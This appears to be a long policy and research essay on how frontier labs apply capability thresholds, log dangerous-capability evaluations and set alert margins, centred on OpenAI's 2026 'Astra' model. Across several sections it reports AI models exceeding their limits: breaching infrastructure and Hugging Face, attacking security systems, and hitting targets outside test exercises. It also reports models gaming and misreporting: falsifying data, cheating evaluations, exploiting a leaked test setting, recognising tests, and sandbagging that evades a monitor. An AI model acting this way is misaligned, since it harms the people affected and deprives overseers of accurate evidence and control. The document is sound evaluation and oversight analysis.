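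Anthropic's experience gives this case some support. An early version of its policy required a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold scale-up, but in October 2024 the company admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. By February 2026 it also found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier AI research threshold, and it described the necessary assessments as "more subjective than we would like".

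But these difficulties concern measurement. To set a risk tolerance, a company has to decide how much danger it may impose on other people, and it can decide that before it can measure the danger well. Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, because developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

### What happened when Astra approached the threshold

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof, OpenAI ordered isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger protection for the weights, and monitoring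 of all of Astra's work as an agent. It paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements and let the others continue.

It is debatable whether this was the halt that the framework calls for. It had not yet been confirmed that the threshold was crossed, and the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, which a company can do quickly. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became this capable, but it did not do so in time. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress, so OpenAI was having to write its rules while already applying them.

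According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the restrictions still kept a significant number of Astra workloads on hold eleven days after the announcement, and monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In case the answers had leaked into its training data, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the published examples cover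 only a few, so OpenAI had to judge whether Astra had met it and chose the more cautious answer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the effect on computing. In the week after 7 August, the number of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) assigned to Astra-class work fell a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analysed.

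OpenAI does not state how large Astra's part was to begin with, but the percentages imply it. For a 17.2% rise to replace 85% of a 59.2% fall, the other models must have started with nearly three times as many GPUs as Astra. So for every 1,000 GPUs in these workloads, the change was roughly this:

| | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 |
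| Total | 1,000 | 977 |

Astra's allocation fell by more than half, while the total fell by about 2%. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models, and staff have given similar accounts. The restriction could reduce the danger from Astra itself, because the model did less work and was under tighter controls, but it did little to reduce the amount of training at the company.

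One week is too short to show how much of the shift the restriction caused. OpenAI had briefly shut down the system that runs code during training on 20 July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and some work on other models may have been recovering from that shutdown anyway. Astra's starting point was also unusual, because most of its computing between 20 July and 6 August had gone to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. The new rules may therefore have interrupted some safety work. OpenAI later gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new environments.

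Less work on Astra does not necessarily mean more work on safer models. A different unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face. Later tests tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so 56% of the time when its production safeguards were absent, while Astra never did. OpenAI has not disclosed which models received the extra GPUs or whether it will use lessons from that work in Astra's successors. If it does, some of the research that the threshold interrupted may have continued on another model.

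The instruction to halt further development does not specify whether it covers only the model at the threshold or also others that might soon reach it. A lab that wants its whole programme to slow when a model crosses a threshold would have to limit total training or decide in advance how the freed computing power may be used. To check that this works, it would need to record computing use by model class before and after each restriction, since anyone looking only at Astra's figures would have inferred a dramatic slowdown.

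## How should dangerous-capability results be measured and logged?

A finding such as "the model reached the High threshold for biology" depends on many decisions about which tasks to set, how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance and how to score its answers. Different decisions could put the same model below the threshold. To compare this year's result with next year's, a lab has to record those decisions along with the score.

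### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a biological evaluation that shows each step. It begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and what currently stops them. The High threshold concerns novices. OpenAI hypothesises that one of their main obstacles is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially in working out why an experiment has failed, so the evaluation tests troubleshooting. If the hypothesis is wrong, even an accurate troubleshooting score is poor evidence of danger.

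One of these tests uses 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed them. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Guessing hardly helps, since there are 16 ways to mark four statements true or false and 1,024 ways to mark ten.

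The next item is the human baseline. In SecureBio's study, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and the 78th-percentile score was 30.8%. OpenAI rounds the second figure to 31% and uses it as an "indicative threshold", a score that counts as evidence that the model has reached the capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the same model, with extra safeguards in Fable 5) uses the same test but sets the bar at the experts' average of 22.1%. Models that score above 50% exceed both bars, but a model that scored 25% would exceed only Anthropic's.

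Evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They may improve the prompts, add tools, allow more computing time or train the model further. OpenAI tried several methods and still describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer, so OpenAI corrects for refusals afterwards, while Anthropic ran the virology test on a helpful-only version.

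Evaluators also need enough questions and enough runs. With 322 questions and a score near 56%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points. With 60 questions, it would be about 12. Asking the same 60 questions repeatedly averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it does not make the questions more representative. Repetition matters more for agents, which can go wrong at any point in a long task. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on attacking the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, giving it five attempts from each of 50 starting points, and it succeeded in 221 of the 250 attempts.

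Astra scored 55.78% on the virology test. If every refusal counts as a success, as in OpenAI's cautious upper estimate, the score is 63.11%. The difference implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Leaving those questions out would give about 60%. SecureBio scored a pre-release version this way and got 57.8%. All these figures are far above 31%, so the way refusals are counted does not affect the conclusion here.

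It does on another of the four tests that OpenAI uses for the High threshold:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score as run | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

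On the tacit-knowledge test, which covers know-how usually learned only in a laboratory, the percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 that Astra refused to give or gave only in part. Whether the model passes depends on those 16 answers. After the correction, Astra is above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High. It says laboratory studies with human participants might still change this conclusion.

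Thresholds are harder to set where experts have not taken the test. OpenAI relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to set the figures for three new tests of the Critical threshold, and it expects to revise them. A lab that revises a threshold should keep the old one in its record, because otherwise a model could appear to have become safer when only the threshold had changed.

### How far the setup alone can move a score

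*More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), varied how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) an agent could use per task. It measured the time horizon on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The token budget matters because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the hardest tasks, which matter most for a danger threshold. One simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

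AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical case in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. Single runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but the cost adds up over many tasks and repeats. Evaluators can check whether a budget is large enough by plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound. Larger budgets do not always help, and on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

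AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap to compare models on its narrow hacking tasks, because without it models succeed so often that time horizons become impossible to calculate. A lab may need to run tests with a fixed budget to compare models, and with a much larger one to decide whether a model is dangerous. It should log the two as separate series, since switching from one to the other in a single series would look like a leap in ability.

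The hardware a test runs on can distort its result. Anthropic tests how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Until June 2026, the test could run on any of several processors, and the measured speed-up depended on which one it used. When Anthropic repeated the test on a fixed processor, Mythos Preview's result rose from 42 times to 61 times. Other models' results changed by different amounts, which also changed the gaps between models. Claude Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6, for example, grew from 16% to 65%.

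### What a log entry needs

A log entry should let a stranger repeat the test a year later, or at least see why a new score is not comparable. These fields cover most of what can go wrong:

- The exact snapshot, or checkpoint, of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some people judged Mythos Preview no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partly because some scores came from an early internal version. The version that partners received in April was much stronger.
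- Safeguards on or off, with separate entries for refusal training and external filters, and a count of refusals. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on browser software, Mythos 5 achieved 78% of the possible steps with safeguards off, while Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, as Anthropic reports.
- Tools, including internet access, the software that runs the agent and the hardware.
- The token budget, along with any limits on turns, time and money. AISI asks evaluators to publish all of these, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too early.
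- The number of attempts, and how the evaluators combined them. On a set of ten long hacking exercises, Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, according to OpenAI. The first figure matters more if an attacker can retry cheaply, and the second if a single failure would expose the attack.
- The grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, and its version. OpenAI found that the public grader for one cyber test could not accurately establish which flaw a model had triggered, so it added an AI agent to check. Scores from before and after such a change belong in different series.
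- The date of the run, the version of the test and the date at which the model's training data ends. Without these, nobody can judge whether the model might have seen the answers.
- Known flaws, such as faulty questions, bugs and leaked answers. In one protein test, models were not supposed to know how many of the candidates were correct. Some interim versions of Astra worked it out from the name of a setting that contained the words "single_true".

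The lab should also keep the transcripts, so that it can rescore old runs when it finds a flaw, and it should never overwrite a published figure. Anthropic lists the old and new values of its training test side by side. In doing so, it disclosed that an earlier system card had printed Opus 4.5's score of 16.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead of the 22.33 that Anthropic's own analysis had found. Filling the published table automatically from the log would prevent that kind of mistake.

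### Why a pass is easier to interpret than a failure

If a model completes a dangerous task, it can do so under at least one set of conditions, and someone can verify the pass by reading the transcript. A failure is harder to verify because the model may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens, refused, misread the instructions, hit a bug or had bad luck. To confirm that it lacks the ability, a reviewer would have to rule out every better way of running the test.

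Astra scored 0% on the protein test. A helpful-only version also scored 0%, so refusals are an unlikely explanation. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Each task had five candidates, one of them correct. If a right answer meant naming that one, random guessing would have scored about 20%. Astra's zero therefore probably reflects how it approached the task more than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because of the leaked setting name.

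Passes need checking too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may also be too high. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using another known flaw that it remembered, but the test was supposed to measure whether it could develop an attack from the flaw provided.

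A run of failures does set a limit on how often a model succeeds. Suppose the model has the same chance *p* of success in each of *n* independent runs. The chance that it never succeeds is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs falls to 5%. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model has no successes in 1,000 runs, the upper bound is therefore about 0.3%, so a lab whose agents perform a million similar tasks could still see about 3,000 successes.

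With few runs, the upper bound on a success rate is very loose. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, while Epoch AI reports zero in ten for every other model at the time. The exact upper bound for zero in ten is 26%, so one of those models could have a true success rate of 25% and still have failed all ten attempts by chance.

The rule also works for unwanted behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put Astra in a simulated research job. In the results, published by OpenAI, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs where the prompt included an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause. For this second set, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate.

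That bound applies only to runs like those in the test. A thousand attempts at one task are weak evidence about other tasks, and if a broken tool made every attempt fail, the attempts were not independent. A log should therefore record the number of distinct tasks as well as the number of runs.

### Tests that every new model passes

Saturated tests are now common in the areas that matter most. OpenAI has retired two cyber tests it used for its High threshold and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. Anthropic used a set of AI research tasks to rule out danger, because a model that failed them could not speed up research much. Mythos 5 exceeds the top human threshold on all but one of these tasks. Anthropic still publishes the scores for comparison but no longer uses them to argue that a model is below its threshold.

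The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a widely used cyber test, are described too vaguely to be solved reliably, and it suspects that the highest achievable score is below 95%. ExploitGym, which presents another test, estimates that only 60–70% of the test's software flaws allow the required attack. If scores on such a test stop rising at 65%, readers could mistake the test's limit for the models' limit. Several early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used tests on which scores were already close to the maximum, which hid a large difference in ability that newer tests revealed.

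Harder tests help for a while. The security company Irregular runs one, FrontierCyber, that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that neither model solved any in the top tier, so the test can still measure improvement. Evaluators can also measure partial progress or how many tokens a model uses. ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 steps. On a test of analysing software without its source code, Astra used about a quarter as many tokens as its predecessor.

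Exercises with people have no fixed maximum score, but they are slow and small. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using AI and gave each team 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease using Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in the field and three were not. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all the specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. But with only six teams, individual talent could explain the result, and there was no team without the model for comparison.

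Sometimes no available test is hard enough. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on information from Anthropic. For known biological weapons, Anthropic now assumes that a model as strong as Mythos 5 has the dangerous ability unless there is compelling evidence against it. This is a sensible response to tests that are too easy if the safeguards already exist, but it is burdensome if the lab still has to build them.

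### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work. It may also deliberately do worse on dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging. Apollo found that Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it may be in a test in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour, including the zero in 20,000, as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

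Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. The UK institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 with a more explicit ban. It often suspected that the setting was simulated, and might have been more careful in a real one. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their task.

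Sandbagging is the greater worry for dangerous-capability results. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The experiment weakens any conclusion that rests on a low score and an innocent-looking transcript, though it does not show that Astra sandbags without instructions.

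Anthropic looked for spontaneous sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Another model scored each one, and a researcher reviewed the nine most suspicious. In six, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing and then did the work. In two, it decided not to try its hardest on part of a biological task, and in the ninth, the model declined to cheat. Anthropic found no worrying case in the final model. This kind of check takes little enough effort to run on every evaluation, but it would miss a model that hid its intentions as well as Astra can when told to.

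Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, and asks the model afterwards whether the situation seemed real. Its measures agree only weakly with one another, so a log that reports a rate of recognition should also state how it was measured.

Labs can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step, with another model simulating the tools. A judge comparing Astra's simulated continuations with the originals mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The difference remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned being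 tested, so stated recognition of the test does not explain it.

Anthropic has also tried to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by weakening the patterns of internal activity associated with it. When Anthropic weakened one of three such patterns, Mythos 5 mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Weakening the other two had smaller and less consistent effects, and weakening some unrelated patterns for comparison also changed behaviour, so the method cannot yet reliably correct a score.

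Evaluators can guard against sandbagging and ordinary underperformance by training the model on successful attempts at the task and testing it again. Anthropic did this when testing whether Mythos 5 could evade its safeguards, and also optimised the prompts automatically. The model first scored below Mythos Preview, but the extra elicitation brought it close to Preview's ordinary level. A lab that logged only the first result would have recorded a decline in a dangerous ability that the model largely still had.

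## How far is a lab from its next capability threshold?

To estimate when its models will reach a capability threshold, a lab needs to know how far away the threshold is and how fast the models are approaching it. Measuring either requires a scale that can still track progress several models later, which a single test rarely can because models soon score near its maximum. The two best-known scales are METR's time horizon, which covers software tasks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Published thresholds are mostly described in words, so a lab that uses either scale must also decide which score corresponds to each one.

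### The time horizon

METR begins by timing people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. A curve of this kind has the form

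chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is 8 hours and *k* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on tasks of 2 hours, so its 80% time horizon is 2 hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. METR times people who are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who knows the project well would probably need less time.

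METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives OpenAI's o3 a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

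That interval is so wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimates for the rest. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

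### The capability index

Epoch AI's index starts from the fact that different models take different benchmarks. It assigns each model one ability score, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, then finds the values that best reproduce all the known results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − B)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *B* the benchmark's difficulty and *s* its steepness. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 should score 50%, and a model at 160 should score 88%. Old and new models can be placed on the same scale without taking the same tests, as long as some models in between took both sets. Epoch can therefore add harder benchmarks without starting the scale again.

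Epoch's units are arbitrary, since it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

An overall score can hide how well a model does on the ability that a threshold concerns. Astra has a higher overall score than Fable 5.1 and holds the record in mathematics, with 170, but it scores lower on software engineering, with 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A lab judging how close it is to automating its own research should probably watch the software score. Neither the software score nor the overall score is much use for biology.

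The index also has a margin of error. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in late 2025, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. At a growth rate of 15 points a year, that interval spans more than five months of progress.

### Where to put the alert

How far an alert threshold must sit below the capability threshold depends on how fast ability grows and how long the safeguards take to prepare. If ability doubles every *D* months and the safeguards take *L* months to prepare, ability will double *L/D* times during the preparation. The alert must therefore sit at

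alert = threshold × 2^(−L/D)

If ability doubles every four months and the lab needs six months to prepare, ability will double one and a half times during preparation, so the alert belongs at about 35% of the threshold. If the doubling time falls to two months, ability will double three times, and the alert belongs at 12.5%. A lab that leaves the alert at 35% will get only three months' warning instead of the six it needs.

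The choice of *D* is harder than the arithmetic. METR's own data give three different doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. The percentages below follow from the formula, with six months of preparation:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Where the alert belongs | Warning from an alert left at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 52% | 9.7 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 38% | 6.5 months |
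| 2024 | 89 days | 24% | 4.4 months |

Even people who knew these data well underestimated progress. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her software forecasts much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at about ten times a year and guessed that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. A lab that has to pick one number should lean towards the shorter doubling time, because wasting some effort on an early alert is better than leaving a dangerous model without safeguards.

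The formula also works only if the lab notices as soon as a model reaches the alert. If the lab tests every three months, a model could pass the alert just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, so the lab has to add those three months to *L*. This lowers the alert from 35% to 21% with a four-month doubling time, and to about 4% with a two-month doubling time. An alert of 4% is so low that it makes sense to start on the safeguards now.

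Measurement error can matter even more. Suppose a lab sets a 50% horizon of 40 hours as a capability threshold. With *D* at four months and *L* at six, its alert is at about 14 hours. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 hours, well below the alert, to 55 hours, above the threshold, so a lab with this result could have months to prepare or could already be too late.

### Whether the scale is even

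A doubling time is useful for prediction only if each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming this. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A lab that measured its doubling time while its models were crossing that range would have predicted later progress too early.

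The human times are also uncertain. METR treats the time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

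If the lab set its threshold on METR's scale, an error that stretches every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the alert, because the alert is a fixed percentage of the threshold. But the error does matter if the threshold is a real job, such as a week of an engineer's work. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

AI may also be much further from doing real jobs than the benchmark suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' ECI scores to estimate their METR horizons and compared these with data on the work that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI (about five doublings) and 41 times as long at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch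 AI had six models attempt some of its own staff's work. None of them met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

This is a good reason to distrust a benchmark as a measure of distance to the AI research thresholds, because those thresholds concern the work of whole teams. It is a weaker reason to distrust one for cyberattacks, where a working exploit in a test is much the same as one outside it.

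There is no stronger reason to think that the index has equal units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. If that is right, the ability the lab cares about may not grow steadily even if the line on the chart is perfectly straight. The best protection is probably to compute the distance to the threshold on several scales and plan for the shortest plausible answer.

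### Buffers in the safety frameworks

The early frameworks measured their margins in training compute instead of ability. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, aimed to set warning tests so that a model that only just triggered them would need six times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency) to become dangerous. Anthropic was to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

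How much time did a sixfold buffer buy? In the normal year that Anthropic now uses as an illustration, effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes

ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years

or nearly ten months. If the pace doubles, it takes about five, which is less than the six months of preparation assumed above. Testing could use up much of the buffer too. If a model just missed the warning level and the next test came after a fourfold scale-up, only a factor of 1.5 remained, and ordinary growth would cover that in a little over two months.

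Compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do, though it appealed to the labs because they know it in advance. Anthropic gave up the sixfold buffer in October 2024. Its new policy called for a full assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Staff were also to forecast informally how test results would change before the next round of testing. Google DeepMind moved to alert thresholds on its tests, set to flag a model that might reach the capability threshold before the next evaluation. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks and began preparing its response, although the model had not reached the capability threshold.

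The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, asks developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they have to keep a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. They also have to estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and explain their assumptions.

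The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. The formula above covers only the first of those three allowances, so a lab that relied on it alone would set too small a margin.

### When a model arrives well above the trend

A steady doubling time is also unrealistic because ability at a lab rises in steps, one model at a time, and a step can be large. Suppose a lab's best model is at 30% of a threshold, just under an alert set at 35%. If the next model is four times as capable, it would be at 120%, and the lab would never see a model between the alert and the threshold.

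Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks and is not directly comparable with Epoch's. On the chart in the Mythos Preview system card, the model is roughly eight points above Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. At the previous rate, that gain would have taken about six months.

Anthropic fitted one straight line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The apparent acceleration depended heavily on the choice. The last column applies the alert calculation to an index that grows by adding points, where the alert sits below the threshold by the growth expected during six months of preparation:

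| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration | Distance from alert to threshold at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times | 14 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times | 34 points |

At the old rate, the distance would have been about 8 points. For scale, 20 points on Epoch's index separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, which came out more than a year later. Nearly every recent model would have triggered an alert set 34 points below a threshold, so it would have been useless as a warning. The steeper line was based on very few models, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the change would last.

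The next model, Opus 4.7, came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and was back on the older trend, which made the steeper one look doubtful. This is consistent with a one-off jump by an unusually strong model, but also with a faster trend that only some of Anthropic's models were following.

By November there was more evidence for a faster trend. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data and concluded that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress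 had jumped once, at Mythos, rather than moved to a faster trend. Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times and made a single jump hard to defend.

A mixture of the two remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart for different families of model and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, matched the data quite well. Six months of growth comes to about 13 points at that rate, compared with about 15 at 1.9 times the old rate. But anyone who believes in the jump should also allow for another one. Mythos Preview landed about five points above the old trend, and adding those five points to the 13 gives 18, so this reading calls for an earlier alert than growth at 1.9 times the old rate.

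Anthropic also treats the pace of progress as a threshold. One of its tests for automated research is whether that pace has doubled, plausibly because of AI. A doubling falls in the middle of METR's range. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and reads METR's findings as showing that the company already has. On pace alone, the company is either close to the threshold or past it, though how much of the acceleration comes from AI is disputed.

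### Seeing the jump during training

Release is a late moment to discover a jump, since staff may already have used the model for weeks, as they had with Mythos Preview. The EU Code asks for lighter tests at trigger points during development, which a company can define by time, training compute or stage of development. To make such tests useful as a warning, a lab could log the following for every large training run:

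- A forecast, written before the run begins, of the score at each planned snapshot, with a range. On the old trend, a model two months after Opus 4.6 should have gained about 2.6 points. A gain of eight would have stood out at once, but only if someone had written down the 2.6.
- The compute used so far and the score on a short, fixed set of tests, at regular multiples of compute. A doubling is a reasonable interval, since the fourfold steps of the early frameworks could use up most of a buffer.
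- The post-training that each snapshot received before its test. A network fresh from pretraining is bad at following instructions and using tools, so its raw score can badly understate what it will soon be able to do. A brief, standard round of post-training makes snapshots easier to compare.
- The model's size and family, and any major change in method. With these, the lab can check whether a jump came from a larger model, as a one-off, or from an improvement that its smaller models will soon share.
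- The dates of the snapshot, the first internal use and the release. A trend drawn through release dates mixes progress with decisions about when to publish, and an unreleased model does not appear on it at all.

The log also needs a rule for snapshots that score above their forecast range. The lab could run the full dangerous-capability tests before training continues, and recalculate every alert using the faster rate of improvement until later models show whether that rate lasts.

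## How much of the lab's research does AI do, and can people still follow it?

A lab whose models improve faster than expected needs to know why. A one-off improvement in training may not repeat. But if AI is doing more of the lab's own research, each new model can help build the next one sooner, and the people in charge may understand less and less of the work. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported on how far this had gone internally.

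### What the companies report

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which makes 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Researchers often run several agents at once. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

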